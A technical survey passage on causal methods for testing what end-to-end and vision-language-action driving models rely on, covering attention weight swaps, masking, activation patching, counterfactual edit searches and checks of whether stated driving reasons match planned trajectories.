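The direct and indirect effects add up to 7 m/s, 1 m/s less than the total effect, because the weights matter slightly more when the sign is absent. In the edited scene, switching from the original weights to the edited ones raises the speed by 6 m/s, from 4 to 10. Attention therefore carries 5 or 6 of the 8 m/s, depending on the scene used for the measurement. Vig and colleagues found that the two effects added up to roughly the total in their language models, which surprised them because the models are nonlinear. An analyst shouldn't count on this in a driving model, so it is best to publish all four speeds.

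If attention carried none of the effect, both speeds in the top row would be 2 m/s and both in the bottom row would be 10 m/s, though the attention map could still change just as much.

The effect that remains when every place gets the same weight in both scenes is called a controlled direct effect. *Average Controlled and Average Natural Micro Direct Effects in Summary Causal Graphs* (2024) warns that subtracting it from the total effect does not generally give an indirect effect, so the difference may not be the part carried by attention. For example, suppose the model with equal weights plans 5 m/s with the sign and 9 m/s without it. The remaining effect is 4 m/s, and subtraction would credit attention with the other 4 m/s, which matches neither 5 nor 6.

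Swapping attention weights between two scenes requires both to have the same set of input positions. Grids and camera images meet this requirement, but deleting a row from PlanT 2.0's object list leaves the original weights with one column too many. The analyst can instead keep the row and change the cue's state, or move the object well away from the route. In a model with several layers, changing the weights in one layer also changes the queries and keys in the next, so the analyst has to set the weights in every layer or report which layers recomputed them.

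### Weights and values

An attention head outputs the sum $\sum_i \alpha_i v_i$, where the weight $\alpha_i$ sets how much the head takes from place $i$ and the value $v_i$ is the information it takes. Deleting a stop sign usually changes both the weights and the values.

Suppose that in the original scene the sign's place has a weight of 0.5 and a value of 8, where the value stands for how strongly the information there calls for braking. It contributes 0.5 × 8 = 4 units of braking. After the deletion, the place has a weight of 0.1 and a value of 0, so it contributes nothing. The two swaps now give very different answers:

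- With the sign present and the edited weights, the contribution is 0.1 × 8 = 0.8, so changing the weights removes 3.2 of the 4 units.
- With the sign absent and the original weights, the contribution is 0.5 × 0 = 0. Restoring the weights brings back no braking, because the place no longer contains any information about a sign.

An analyst who ran only the second swap would conclude that attention carried none of the effect, even though all the information about the sign passed through the attention layer. If a traffic light gets the same attention weight whether it is red or green, swapping the weights has no effect in either direction.

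Swapping the attention layer's whole output, which combines weights and values, is therefore a useful second experiment. If swapping the output restores the braking but swapping the weights doesn't, the effect passes through the attention layer but not through changes in the weights. A heat map can't show such an effect because it displays only the weights.

### Kim and Canny's filter

Kim and Canny used an early version of this kind of test in 2017, a blob-masking filter that cleaned up their attention maps. To choose the regions to mask, they scattered 500 random points over the images, more densely where attention was high, and outlined each group of points close together in space and time.

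The recordings with 62% spurious regions came from the company Comma.ai and cover about seven hours of highway and city driving by day and night. The recordings with 58% spurious regions came from a Hyundai research centre at Berkeley and cover about an hour of daytime highway driving. A third set, about eight hours of city driving from Udacity, has no reported share of spurious regions.

The paper is inconsistent about how it masked regions. The introduction describes setting a region's attention weights to zero, but the method section describes blacking out the pixels. Zeroing the weights leaves the image unchanged and tests whether the prediction depends on the region through attention, while blacking out the pixels tests whether it depends on the region's content by any route. The two tests differ less here than they would in the Waymo model, because in Kim and Canny's network the current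 image reaches the steering prediction mainly through the attention layer.

The true share of spurious regions may be lower, because the filter could discard redundant cues, such as clear lane markings on both sides. The method also measures the loss of accuracy rather than the change in steering, so a region that changed the prediction without making it worse would count as spurious.

### Blocking attention to an object

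To block attention to an object, the analyst adds a huge negative number to the object's scores before the softmax, which makes its weights zero. As with a deleted object, the softmax then redistributes the freed weight, so blocking a stop sign with a weight of 0.5 doubles all the other weights. The plan might change because the model now uses more information from a parked car, rather than because it has lost the sign. A control that blocks irrelevant places with about the same total weight would show how much this redistribution affects the plan.

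The analyst also has to choose which tokens to block from attending to an object, such as a sign. If only the waypoint tokens are blocked, they can still get information about the sign from neighbouring tokens that attended to it in earlier layers. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026), for example, leaves the states computed before the intervention in place. If every other token is blocked in every layer, the result is almost the same as deleting the sign, so the test no longer shows which attention path carried the effect.

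*ReactBench-AD* (2026) provides an unusually clean example because the information it blocks can reach the trajectory by only one route. The VLA models Alpamayo 1.5 and Alpamayo 2 write a short text about the driving decision before a separate module plans the trajectory. Each token in the language model depends only on earlier tokens, and the images come before the text, so the text cannot affect the image tokens. It can affect the trajectory only if the trajectory module attends to the tokens generated after the images. *ReactBench-AD* blocked attention to all of these tokens, including the markers after the text, which might also contain information about it.

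They did this in 300 unedited scenes, starting the planner from the same random noise with and without the block. Over four seconds, blocking moved the plan by an average of 0.89 metres in Alpamayo 1.5 and 0.55 metres in Alpamayo 2. Changing only the starting noise moved the plans by 0.68 and 0.69 metres. Since the two models are about equally sensitive to noise, Alpamayo 2 seems to depend less on its text. A stop sign in the image is much harder to isolate, because information about it can spread to other image patches and to the text.

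### Raising the weights and replacing the content

In *Inference-Time Attention Steering for Vision-Language-Action Driving Models*, Prasad, Ullrich and Graichen (2026) increased attention instead of blocking it. In 50 simulated lane-change scenes, they added up to 4 to Alpamayo 1's attention scores for the image patches that showed a vehicle ahead. Adding 4 multiplies a weight by about 55 before the softmax rescales it. Doing this in the last eight layers moved the plan by an average of 17 centimetres. In a smaller test of five scenes, changing the first eight layers moved it by only 2 centimetres, and changing all 36 moved it by 68.

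Attention weights can therefore influence this model's plan, although the effect is small compared with the noise. Prasad and colleagues repeated three scenes with different random seeds, and the unmodified plans differed from each other by 3.23 metres on average. They could detect the effect only because they used the same seed for each pair of runs. They also note that they never raised the attention to other patches for comparison. The plan may have responded to the disturbance in general rather than to the vehicle.

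The model's written reasoning never changed when the researchers modified its attention, a result that could easily have been mistaken for robustness. But when they logged every attention calculation, they found that the software had used a faster attention routine to generate the text, and that routine didn't include the modification. Analysts should check that an intervention was applied before reporting that it had no effect.

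*VLG-Drive* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether changing the cells with the most attention affects the planned route more than changing other cells. Its planner attends to a grid of 1,530 cells covering three camera views. The researchers took the 5% of cells with the most attention and replaced their contents with the average for the same camera. This moved the waypoints by 0.717 metres on average, compared with 0.066 metres for the same number of random cells and 0.0009 metres for the 5% with the least attention. The test used only 12 scenes, but these differences are large.

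This is good evidence that the map shows which cells the planner gets its information from. The result is expected, because the planner receives the scene almost entirely through this attention, and a cell with almost no weight can hardly affect the result. But the experiment doesn't identify the objects behind the effect, because the cells contain features from the last layer of a vision-language model, which has already mixed information from different parts of the images.

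### Activation patching

Activation patching copies part of a model's internal state from one run into another. The analyst runs the original and edited scenes, saves the internal states, then repeats one run with a chosen piece of the other's state inserted. Swapping attention weights is one example, but the piece can also be a value, a head's output or the whole state of a token. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) gives a formula for the effect, which for a driving test becomes

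$$\text{Patching effect} = Y(x';\, h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell^{\text{orig}}) - Y(x')$$

Here $Y$ is the planned speed, and $h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell^{\text{orig}}$ means that a state in layer $\ell$ takes its value from the original run.

Suppose the model plans 10 m/s after the stop sign is removed, and 3 m/s when the analyst then inserts the original state of the sign's image patches. That state is enough to restore most of the braking. To test whether it is also necessary, the analyst inserts the edited state into the original run. If the model still brakes, another part of the network must also contain the information about the sign. *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* (2026) patches in both directions and also uses mixtures of the two states, from a quarter to a full replacement.

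The main risk is that a patched state may never occur in normal driving. When the edited scene runs with the original attention weights, the model attends strongly to empty road where the sign was. It never had to handle this combination in training, so it might brake unnecessarily. Deleting whole inputs can be even more disruptive. Chembu and colleagues needed a category for degenerate trajectories when they masked the inputs of several models.

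A control patch can help detect this problem. The analyst inserts the same piece of state from a scene with an irrelevant edit, such as removing a parked car. If the plan changes nearly as much as it did with the relevant edit, the patching itself is disruptive. The mixtures are also useful, because a plan that changes smoothly is more reassuring than one that jumps.

Another useful check is to insert a run's own state back into that run, which should change nothing. *VLADriveBench* (2026) did this with the stored states of Alpamayo's reasoning text and reproduced the trajectory exactly. This check finds mistakes in the code, but it can't detect an unnatural combination of states.

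### Switching off whole inputs

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Causality of End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, tested larger pieces of a model. They built DriveInsight, a model for the CARLA simulator. Its planner attends to a top-down feature map computed from cameras and lidar, and to separate inputs from the simulator, such as the route, traffic lights and stop signs. Li and colleagues set one input at a time to zero and let the model drive. The driving score, out of 100, combines the share of the route completed with penalties for infractions.

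| Input set to zero | Driving score |
|---|---|
| None | 95.30 |
| Command (such as "left") | 96.61 |
| Stop signs | 94.91 |
| Obstacles | 94.86 |
| Map | 94.55 |
| Previous speeds | 93.92 |
| Current speed | 88.61 |
| Camera and lidar features | 51.66 |
| Traffic lights | 49.74 |
| Target point | 32.64 |
| Detailed route | 20.64 |

Li and colleagues concluded that the map, command, stop signs and obstacles are insignificant for the final plan. For obstacles, this is almost certainly too strong, since the cameras and lidar still detect them. The same may be true of stop signs. The results show that the model can plan without each separate input, but not that its plan doesn't depend on what the input describes. Zeroing the stop-sign input together with the camera and lidar features wouldn't show whether stop signs matter, because the model drives badly without those features anyway. Removing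 the sign from both the simulated street and the separate input would be a better test.

Li and colleagues also measured how sensitive the planned waypoints were to small changes in each input. Near junctions, the plan became more sensitive to the stop-sign input, even though removing that input hardly changed the score. An input can evidently influence individual plans without being needed to complete the drive.

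Some inputs were randomly hidden during training, so a missing input was less likely to disrupt the model. But this training also made the model less dependent on any single input, which may be one reason so many of the removals had little effect.

Editing an input and zeroing it sometimes gave different results. Changing a green light to red made the car brake before the stop line, as expected from the large drop in score without traffic lights. But changing only the detailed route or only the target point had little effect on where the car went, although zeroing either one lowered the score by more than 60 points. When Li and colleagues changed both, the car followed the new instructions, even when these led in the wrong direction or towards the edge of the road.

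### Effects that leave little trace at the handoff

*What Do They See?* also looked inside Alpamayo 1 while removing objects from its camera view. Panda and colleagues concentrated on the language model's last token before the trajectory module takes over. For each removal, they measured how much this token's state changed, using one minus the cosine similarity between the original and edited runs. They also measured the change in the error of the model's best plan, relative to the path the human drove. They then divided each measure at its median:

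| | Large change in error | Small change in error |
|---|---|---|
| **Large change at the token** | 33.0% | 16.9% |
| **Small change at the token** | 16.9% | 33.1% |

Panda and colleagues call the bottom-left group "silent". In this group, which makes up 16.9% of removals, the error changed noticeably but the token hardly changed. They concluded that the influence bypassed the token entirely.

The model's design makes this plausible. In *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation*, Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined the code and found no separate interface between reasoning and planning. The trajectory module attends to the keys and values that the language model stored for all its tokens, and *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) notes that it does so in every layer. The module can therefore get information about a car from the image patches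 that show it, without going through the last token.

The 16.9% itself is weak evidence for such a route. Splitting both measures at their medians makes the silent group the same size as the group at the top right. Each would contain 25% of the removals if the two measures were unrelated, and none if they ranked the removals identically. Random variation in the plans could produce a group of 16.9% even if every real effect passed through the token. Also, a change in error is not the same as a change in the plan.

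A small cosine difference doesn't show that a token carries little information, either. Suppose its state consists of two numbers, (100, 1) in the original run and (100, −1) in the edited one. One minus their cosine similarity is about 0.0002, which is also the median that Panda and colleagues measured at the handoff. If the trajectory module uses only the second number, its input has reversed sign. A large cosine difference, meanwhile, could be in a direction that the module doesn't use.

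Panda and colleagues report that differences between the runs were typically 47 to 106 times as large in the trajectory module as at the token, depending on object type. In some silent cases the factor was over 1,000. They describe the module as a sensitive amplifier, which may be right. But silent cases are by definition those with a small change at the token, so dividing by that change is bound to give a large ratio. And if the effect reached the module by another route, the ratio doesn't measure amplification.

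They acknowledge that comparing states can't identify which computations cause a difference in the plan. Activation patching could, but they report no results from it. With the random seed fixed, an analyst could take the last token's keys and values from the original run and insert them into every layer of the edited run. If this restored the original plan, the token would be enough to carry the effect. If it didn't, the analyst could instead restore the keys and values of the removed object's image patches, leaving the last token as it was in the edited run. If that restored the original plan, the trajectory module would be getting the information directly from the patches.

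## Checking which feature of the cue the model uses

Suppose activation patching shows that the image patches of a stop sign carry the information that makes a model brake. The analyst still doesn't know which feature of the sign the model uses. Deleting the sign removes its shape, colour and lettering together, so it would affect a model that brakes for any red object on a pole in the same way as one that recognises stop signs. The attention map is little help, because it gives a single weight to the whole object or patch. To find out which feature matters, the analyst has to change each one separately.

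### Taking a stop sign apart

A model could stop because of the sign's shape and colour, its lettering, the stop line or the layout of the junction. It could also have learned that cars stop at this place. The easiest way to separate these causes is to start with a bare junction that has no sign, stop line or painted STOP, and to give the ego vehicle the same steady approach every time.

| Possible feature | Test scene | Result if the feature is enough |
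|---|---|---|
| Junction layout | Bare junctions, including ones outside the training data | The model stops at all of them |
| Remembered place | A bare junction from the training data and a similar unfamiliar one | It stops only at the familiar one |
| Shape and colour | Bare junction plus a red octagon without lettering | It stops |
| Lettering | Bare junction plus a white rectangular plate that reads STOP | It stops |
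| Stop line | Bare junction plus the line | It stops |

If the model already stops at the bare junction, adding features there can't show which one it uses. If no single feature makes the model stop, it may need several together, so the analyst should also add the complete sign. The white plate is unusual at a junction and might make the model slow down for that reason alone, so the analyst should also test a control plate with a different word.

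An object-list model's input format rules out some of these features. For a stop sign, PlanT 2.0 receives only a stop-line box, and only while the sign applies to the ego vehicle and the vehicle hasn't yet stopped for it. The model therefore can't use the sign's shape or lettering, and it doesn't need to infer whether the sign applies.

A camera model has to work out which road a stop sign applies to. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes two types of training scene at junctions where only one road has stop signs. In one, the sign and line are on the ego vehicle's road, so the vehicle must stop. In the other, they are on the cross street, so braking would be wrong. These scenes would also make a good test, because a model that brakes for every octagon it sees would stop in both.

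*TrafficSignBench* (2026) separates the effect of a sign's meaning from that of its presence. The experiment took a version of PlanT 2.0 further trained on traffic signs and removed the information about which sign each one was, leaving its plate in the scene as an anonymous object. Over 580 pairs of runs, compliance fell from 90.3% to 28.9%, so the model was using the signs' identity. The remaining 28.9% roughly indicates how often a model can comply without knowing what the sign is. For one crosswalk sign, compliance stayed at 100% because the road markings and visible pedestrians gave the same cue.

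A model can pass a stop-sign test just by driving slowly. *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) compared two camera models on routes where most of the stop signs were words painted on the road. The slower model obeyed more of them. The paper attributes this to the model's low speed, because the simulator checks whether the vehicle slows to 2 m/s in a set area. Repeating the routes with the painted words erased would test that explanation.

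### Familiar places

Memory of a place is harder to rule out, because anything about a familiar junction can serve as a reminder. *Driving on Memory* (Löwens, Funke and Condurache, 2026) measured how well a planner drives from such memory by replacing its camera input with stored features from up to ten earlier drives within 20 metres of the same spot. These features describe the road but not the current traffic. On the NAVSIMv1 benchmark, the planner scored 91.1 out of 100, compared with 93.7 with cameras and 72.9 with neither cameras nor memories. In most of the scenes examined where the planner stopped at a red light or crosswalk, the ego vehicle's initial motion already indicated braking, and the remembered layout helped the planner continue braking.

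This planner had special training in using memories, so its score doesn't show that ordinary camera models memorise places. Löwens and colleagues also tested ordinary models with training and test data from different areas, and found no support for the idea that they do. *Don't Test Where You Trained* (2026) is less reassuring. At a wide Boston junction without lane markings, two models followed the one path that the training drives had taken. After training on data split by area, one turned right and went off the road, while the other drifted left but still scored 0.84 out of 1. The two papers disagree about how common memorisation is, so it seems wise to include unfamiliar junctions in any stop-sign test.

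### The perturbation study of PlanT 2.0

Gerstenecker and colleagues changed PlanT 2.0's object list by hand and observed how its planned path and speed changed. Roadworks, which consisted of a warning sign with cones behind it, made the model swerve even when they were in another lane. If the researchers had only deleted roadworks from the ego vehicle's lane, the model would probably have seemed to drive well, swerving when the roadworks were there and driving straight when they weren't.

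Gerstenecker and colleagues also left the roadworks in the ego vehicle's lane and removed only the cones. The model planned to drive straight into the sign. They concluded that it reacts to the cones and ignores the sign. Their example shows that the sign alone isn't enough to make the model avoid the roadworks. Keeping the cones and removing the sign would complete the test.

They trace the needless swerves and the ignored sign to the lack of variety in CARLA's obstacles. The cones always accompany the sign, so the model can ignore one of them without performing worse. In addition, the model's input includes static objects only from roadworks scenarios, where the expert usually has to steer around them. The mere presence of such an object therefore predicted a swerve well during training, which did little to teach the model to check the object's lane.

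The model uses its own rotation as a shortcut that doesn't involve any object. In all four scenarios that Gerstenecker and colleagues tested, rotating the vehicle by about 10 to 15 degrees was enough to make the model plan to drive into oncoming traffic. The training data contain only successful drives by an expert that waits until the road is clear, so they contain hardly any examples of a vehicle that has started to turn out and then needs to wait. Training on slightly shifted and rotated positions reduced this problem but didn't remove it.

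Two further tests followed the same pattern:

- In one scenario, a parked car pulls out in front of the ego vehicle. The model slowed before the car moved, apparently because it recognised the arrangement of parked cars. But when the ego vehicle was less than 6 metres away, the model planned to drive on at 36 km/h and hit the car. The simulator times the parked car's move by the ego vehicle's speed, so the training data contained no late cut-ins.
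- Raising the speed limit from 50 to 120 km/h moved the planned stop closer to a crossing pedestrian. Without its current speed as an input, the model seems to have inferred from a higher limit that it was travelling faster and needed more distance to brake.

An attention map would probably have missed most of this. It might have given a hint by highlighting the cones, which are separate objects from the sign, but a viewer would have found that sensible. Highlighting roadworks in the wrong lane also looks reasonable, even though their position doesn't affect the model's plan. The ego vehicle's rotation has no token of its own to highlight. It changes the coordinates of everything around the vehicle, and the map could keep highlighting an oncoming car while the model plans to drive into its path.

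The study relies on a few scenes per finding, all in simulation. In a larger follow-up, *Fail2Drive*, the same researchers (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) built 100 pairs of routes with the same place and traffic but one deliberate change, such as a cone in the next lane or a stop sign with an altered surface. PlanT 2.0 successfully completed 85.0% of the original routes and 58.0% of the changed ones. A rule-based driver completed 97.0% and 95.3%, so nearly all the changed routes were drivable.

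### Searching for the smallest edit

Hand-made edits test only the features the analyst thinks of. The reverse method starts with the model's decision and searches for the smallest change to the scene that would alter that decision. Searching over individual pixels tends to produce faint noise that changes the output but means nothing to a person, so the search needs an editor that produces only plausible scenes.

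In 2022, Jacob, Zablocki and colleagues, in *STEEX*, did this for a network that looks at a street photograph and decides between "move forward" and "stop". An image generator $G$ redraws the photograph from its layout $S$ (which pixels are road, car, traffic light and so on) and a code $z_c$ for the appearance of each category $c$. The search adjusts the codes to minimise

$$L_{\text{decision}}\big(M(G(S, z)),\, y\big) + \lambda \sum_{c} \lVert z_c - z_c^{0} \rVert^2$$

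Here $M$ is the decision network, $y$ is the opposite decision and $z^0$ holds the original codes. The first term is large until the decision changes, the second penalises large edits, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them.

The search changed the decision more than 99.5% of the time. The analyst can also restrict it to one category. In one scene, turning the traffic light green was enough to change the decision to "move forward" even though a stopped car blocked the way. Jacob and colleagues also restricted the search to buildings and found that red or green gleams on building fronts could change the decision.

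STEEX can't move anything, because the layout is fixed. Zemni, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *OCTET*, used a generator that builds the image from 40 "blobs", which correspond roughly to objects. Each has a position and shape $\phi_k$ and an appearance $\psi_k$. The decision term is the same, but the penalty becomes

$$\lambda \sum_{k=1}^{40} \lVert \phi_k - \phi_k^{0} \rVert_1 + \lVert \psi_k - \psi_k^{0} \rVert_1$$

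where $\lambda$ applies to both parts. This form of distance favours large changes to a few objects over small changes to many.

Zemni and colleagues also tested whether the edits help people understand a model. They trained a network to judge whether the car could turn right, and deliberately biased it so that cars on the left also influenced its answer. Twenty people saw example images with the network's decisions and OCTET's edits, and another twenty saw only the images and decisions. The first group then predicted the network's decisions on new images with 70% accuracy, compared with 52.5% for the second. When asked what they had learned about the network, 65% of the first group mentioned the left side, but nobody in the second group did.

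Both methods explain networks that choose between a few actions. Cardiel, Zablocki and colleagues (2026), in *DRIV-EX*, applied the idea to a language model that reads a description of motorway traffic, chooses a lane change and writes a trajectory. The search looks for a new description $x$ that solves

$$\min_{x}\; c(x^0, x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad y^* = \arg\max_{w} P_M(w \mid y_{<T},\, x)$$

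The function $c$ measures how far $x$ is from the original description $x^0$ and from fluent text. The constraint requires the target decision $y^*$ to be the model's most likely next word at step $T$, where the model states its decision, given the preceding words $y_{<T}$. DRIV-EX first treats the words as points in a continuous space and calculates which way to move them to make the target decision more likely. A language model then rewrites the description, biased towards those points and the original wording. After 15 rounds, DRIV-EX keeps the rewrite closest to the original among those that change the decision.

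Cardiel and colleagues tried to turn safe decisions into dangerous ones in planners built on three language models. They succeeded in 61.3%, 69.4% and 34.4% of cases, compared with 49.3%, 42.9% and 30.0% for the best competing method on each. They also trained a planner to base its lane changes on whether its own vehicle was a car or a truck. Their search changed that word in 89.5% of its successful edits, and changed the average irrelevant word in only 8.0%.

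The search often made the ordinary planner change lanes to the right by increasing the vehicle's sideways speed to the right. Cardiel and colleagues call this a shortcut. That may be too harsh, since a vehicle already moving quickly to the right probably is changing lanes. Retraining the planner without sideways speed and acceleration reduced collisions only from 753 to 736.

### What a search can miss or invent

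Usually many small edits would change a decision, and the search returns only one or a few of them. Jacob and colleagues note that a driving decision might change because of the lights, the road markings, the visibility or a new pedestrian. The search is also limited to edits that the editor can make. STEEX can't show that the distance to the car ahead matters, and DRIV-EX can't add or remove a vehicle because the length of the description is fixed. The model may therefore rely on a feature that doesn't appear in the result.

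The search can also exploit a flaw in the generator. It looks for anything that changes the decision, so if the generator draws cars in a way that confuses the network, the search is likely to find this. STEEX's images also differ slightly from the original in regions the search wasn't meant to change, because the generator can't reproduce a photograph exactly. The gleams on buildings may therefore reflect a real weakness of the network, or may come partly from the generator.

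The analyst can first run the network on the redrawn image, before any edit, to check that the decision is unchanged. Even if it is, the result of an edit is best treated as a suggestion. If gleams on buildings seem to matter, the analyst can add them to new scenes with a simulator or a different editor, and add similar gleams in a neutral colour as a control.

### How many scenes support a general claim

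One clear failure refutes the claim that a model always takes an obstacle's lane into account, but supporting the claim takes many more scenes. If a model passes all of $n$ independent scenes, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is roughly $3/n$, or 5% for 60 scenes and 1% for 300.

Rare failures matter here, as Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) found in *Causal Agents* when they studied models that predict where a Waymo vehicle will go. Five people watched each recorded scene and marked every road user that affected the vehicle's driving. The researchers counted a road user as relevant if at least one person marked it, then deleted the other 87%.

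In most scenes the prediction error changed by 0.1 metres or less, but in a few it changed by more than a metre, and by as much as 8 metres. If one scene in a hundred has such a large change, a test of 50 scenes will include none of them about 60% of the time. The average error can also change little when increases and decreases cancel out. One model's average error rose only from 0.376 to 0.395 metres, but its error in each scene changed by an average of 0.141 metres regardless of direction, or 37.5% of the original average error. Across the models, this percentage ranged from 25% to 38%.

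Some of this sensitivity may come from the size of the edit. Deleting all the irrelevant road users changed the error by 0.131 metres on average, almost as much as deleting the relevant ones (0.145). But the change was 0.051 metres when the number of irrelevant road users deleted matched the number of relevant ones. Roelofs and colleagues suggest that nearly empty scenes are unfamiliar to the models, and that the models partly infer where the road is from parked cars. Control edits should therefore remove the same number of objects as the target edit.

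Rahimi, Luan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer* that some of the changes may be correct, because people judged the road users individually but the test removed them in groups. In simulated crowds, removing more than two individually irrelevant neighbours often changed what the person being studied ought to do. The labels also leave out indirect effects, such as when an elderly pedestrian makes someone else step into the ego vehicle's path. Rahimi and colleagues found that recent models handled the removal of irrelevant neighbours fairly well but struggled with indirect effects.

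*Super Agents and Confounders* (Jost, Paparusso et al., 2026) used the Waymo labels to test two newer models. Deleting irrelevant road users changed the models' error by 12.7% and 17.0%, while deleting relevant ones changed it by 61.7% and 72.7%. These models separate the two groups much better, but a direct comparison with the 2022 figures is unreliable because the models and training data differ.

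They also trained another prediction model five times with the same data and design but different random seeds. For each road user, they calculated whether its presence improved or worsened the prediction, on average, across different combinations of the other road users. The results were consistent when they repeated the calculation on a single trained copy, but the five copies agreed with each other little more than chance would predict. If driving models vary as much, showing that a design leads to reliance on the right features would require testing several retrained copies, because even 300 scenes tested on one copy can't show this.

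The choice of scenes matters as much as their number. Three hundred edits at ten junctions can miss a problem that occurs only at an eleventh. A test of a claim about stop signs should include junctions outside the training area, different approach speeds, day and night, and worn or partly hidden signs. If all the scenes are sunny four-way junctions in one city, the conclusion applies only to junctions like those.

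## Testing models that state their reasons in words

Many VLA models write a short explanation before planning, such as "Nudge right due to the stopped truck blocking the left side of our lane". The explanation identifies a manoeuvre and a cue, so the analyst doesn't have to guess from a heat map which object to edit. The analyst can then remove the truck and test the explanation, the attention and the driving in the same pair of runs.

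The Alpamayo models attend to the image both while writing their reasons and while planning, so a map recorded during the writing could highlight the truck even if the trajectory module attends to something else. For a claim about driving, the analyst should record the trajectory module's attention.

### Removing the object that the model names

The analyst compares the two runs by asking whether the stated reason changes, whether the trajectory changes, and whether the new trajectory carries out the newly stated manoeuvre. Suppose a model plans to stop and names a pedestrian on the crossing as the reason. With the pedestrian removed, the results might be:

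| New explanation | New plan | Possible reading |
|---|---|---|
| The road is clear, so keep going | Drives on | Words and plan both respond, and they agree |
| The road is clear, so keep going | Stops | The plan depends on something the words leave out, such as past deceleration |
| Stop for the red light | Stops | The light was a redundant cue, or the text just names something that would justify stopping |
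| Stop for the pedestrian | Drives on | The plan responds but the words don't |
| Stop for the pedestrian | Stops | Neither responds, or the edit left traces of the pedestrian |

Even the result in the top row doesn't show that the plan depends on the words. The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) points out that some models produce the text and the trajectory from the same visual features, without the trajectory explicitly depending on the text. In such a model, removing the pedestrian would change both. The same problem affects *Lost in Fog* (2026), which disturbed the sensor input of Alpamayo 1. The plan moved by 21.8 metres on average when the stated reason changed, and by 4.1 metres when it didn't, but severe disturbances may simply have changed both the reason and the plan.

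Manalu and colleagues ran the removal test on AutoVLA, Alpamayo 1 and Alpamayo-1.5, using 425 edited cases in total, and inspected the results by hand. The removed object never appeared in the new explanations as present or relevant, but the new trajectory did not always match the manoeuvre in the new explanation. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5's explanation described a nudge to the right when a truck was in the scene. With the truck removed, the explanation described a nudge to the left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but the planned path was almost the same.

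The result for the words is encouraging, but the test is fairly easy to pass. Any model that describes what is in front of it will stop mentioning an object that has been removed, whether or not the object affected the plan. Mismatches between the words and the plan are more informative, but Manalu and colleagues do not report how many there were.

A count would also need a baseline, because mismatches are common without any edit. Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, examined 150 explanations from Alpamayo-1.5, each with its plan. They judged 50 explanations unreliable, 43 because the explanation relied on something the images didn't support. Of the 100 plans with a reliable explanation, 26 did not carry out the stated manoeuvre. Seven of these 26 were unsafe, compared with 2 of the other 74. Yu and colleagues chose the scenes for variety, so the rate of mismatches in everyday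 driving may differ.

The stated reason can also change from one random seed to another. Running the original scene with several seeds shows how often this happens. The plan can change even when the text stays the same. For example, "keep lane" can describe a plan that gives a cyclist plenty of room or one that passes too close. This is one reason *What Do They See?* measured trajectories rather than text.

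### Changing the words and keeping the scene

To test whether the plan depends on the words, Manalu and colleagues kept the images unchanged and edited the explanation before the model planned its trajectory. They changed the stated decision in three ways: rewriting it with a language model, negating it with a fixed template, or replacing it with a decision from another scene. In other tests, they deleted the text or replaced it with meaningless filler of the same length. They included a fourth model, ORION.

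A model might react to any change in wording, so they paraphrased each explanation as a control. For an edit $T$ in a given scene, they measured

$$\Delta_T = \mathrm{ADE}(a_T, a_{\text{self}}) - \mathrm{ADE}(a_{\text{para}}, a_{\text{self}})$$

Here $a_{\text{self}}$ is the plan that follows the model's own explanation, $a_T$ the plan after the edit, and $a_{\text{para}}$ the plan after the paraphrase. If an edit moves the plan by 0.8 metres and the paraphrase moves it by 0.3, the effect is 0.5 metres.

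These are the average effects in metres on two collections of recorded driving, DriveLM and PhysicalAI-AV. The last column shows how far the plan moved when the researchers blanked the cameras.

| Model and data | Text deleted | Filler | Decision from another scene | Decision rewritten | Decision negated | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.450 | 0.393 | 0.012 | 0.196 | 0.016 | 2.37 |
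| ORION, DriveLM | 0.178 | 0.194 | 0.022 | −0.018 | 0.107 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.667 | 0.440 | 0.112 | 0.261 | 0.037 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo 1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.219 | 0.027 | 0.070 | 0.483 | 0.101 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.005 | 0.098 | 0.475 | 0.639 | 0.600 | 3.28 |

Removing the reasoning text changed the behavior of AutoVLA and ORION more than replacing it with text that had the wrong meaning. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter et al., 2026) distinguishes functional reasoning, which improves performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model reached its decision. AutoVLA may need some text where its reasoning normally appears in order to plan normally, but this wouldn't make the text a true account of the plan.

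Alpamayo-1.5 showed the opposite pattern. Deleting its explanation barely changed its plan, while all three changes to the explanation's meaning did change it. Rewriting the decision had the largest effect, 19.46% of the effect of blanking the cameras. Manalu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and action are only weakly coupled.

Whether 19.46% is small depends on how much the edited text should have changed the plan. Changing "nudge right" to "nudge left" should move the plan by perhaps a metre, while changing "stop" to "proceed" at 10 m/s should move its end point by tens of metres. The average of 0.639 metres mixes such cases, and because ADE measures distance but not direction, it doesn't show whether the plan moved as the new text described. Subtracting the distance due to rewording from the total can also understate the effect of meaning. If new wording moves the plan half a metre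 forwards and new meaning moves it half a metre sideways, the total is 0.71 metres and the subtraction leaves only 0.21. Measuring how close each plan came to the manoeuvre in the edited text would be more informative.

*VLADriveBench* checked the direction of the effect. On an empty simulated road, text about a pedestrian shortened Alpamayo-1.5's two-second plan by 0.35 metres on average, and text calling for acceleration lengthened it by 0.08 metres. These effects added up when the model drove the vehicle. When text about a non-existent car was inserted at every step, the vehicle travelled 20.1 metres less than normal in 5.9 seconds.

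The researchers then put obstacles in the simulated road and inserted text stating that the road was clear. The vehicle hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four, but it always stopped for a car that filled the lane. Without the inserted text, it stopped every time. The text seems to influence driving more when the visual evidence is weak. Alpamayo-1.5 learned from real camera images, so the simulated ones may have weakened that evidence, and *VLADriveBench* treats these effect sizes as upper limits.

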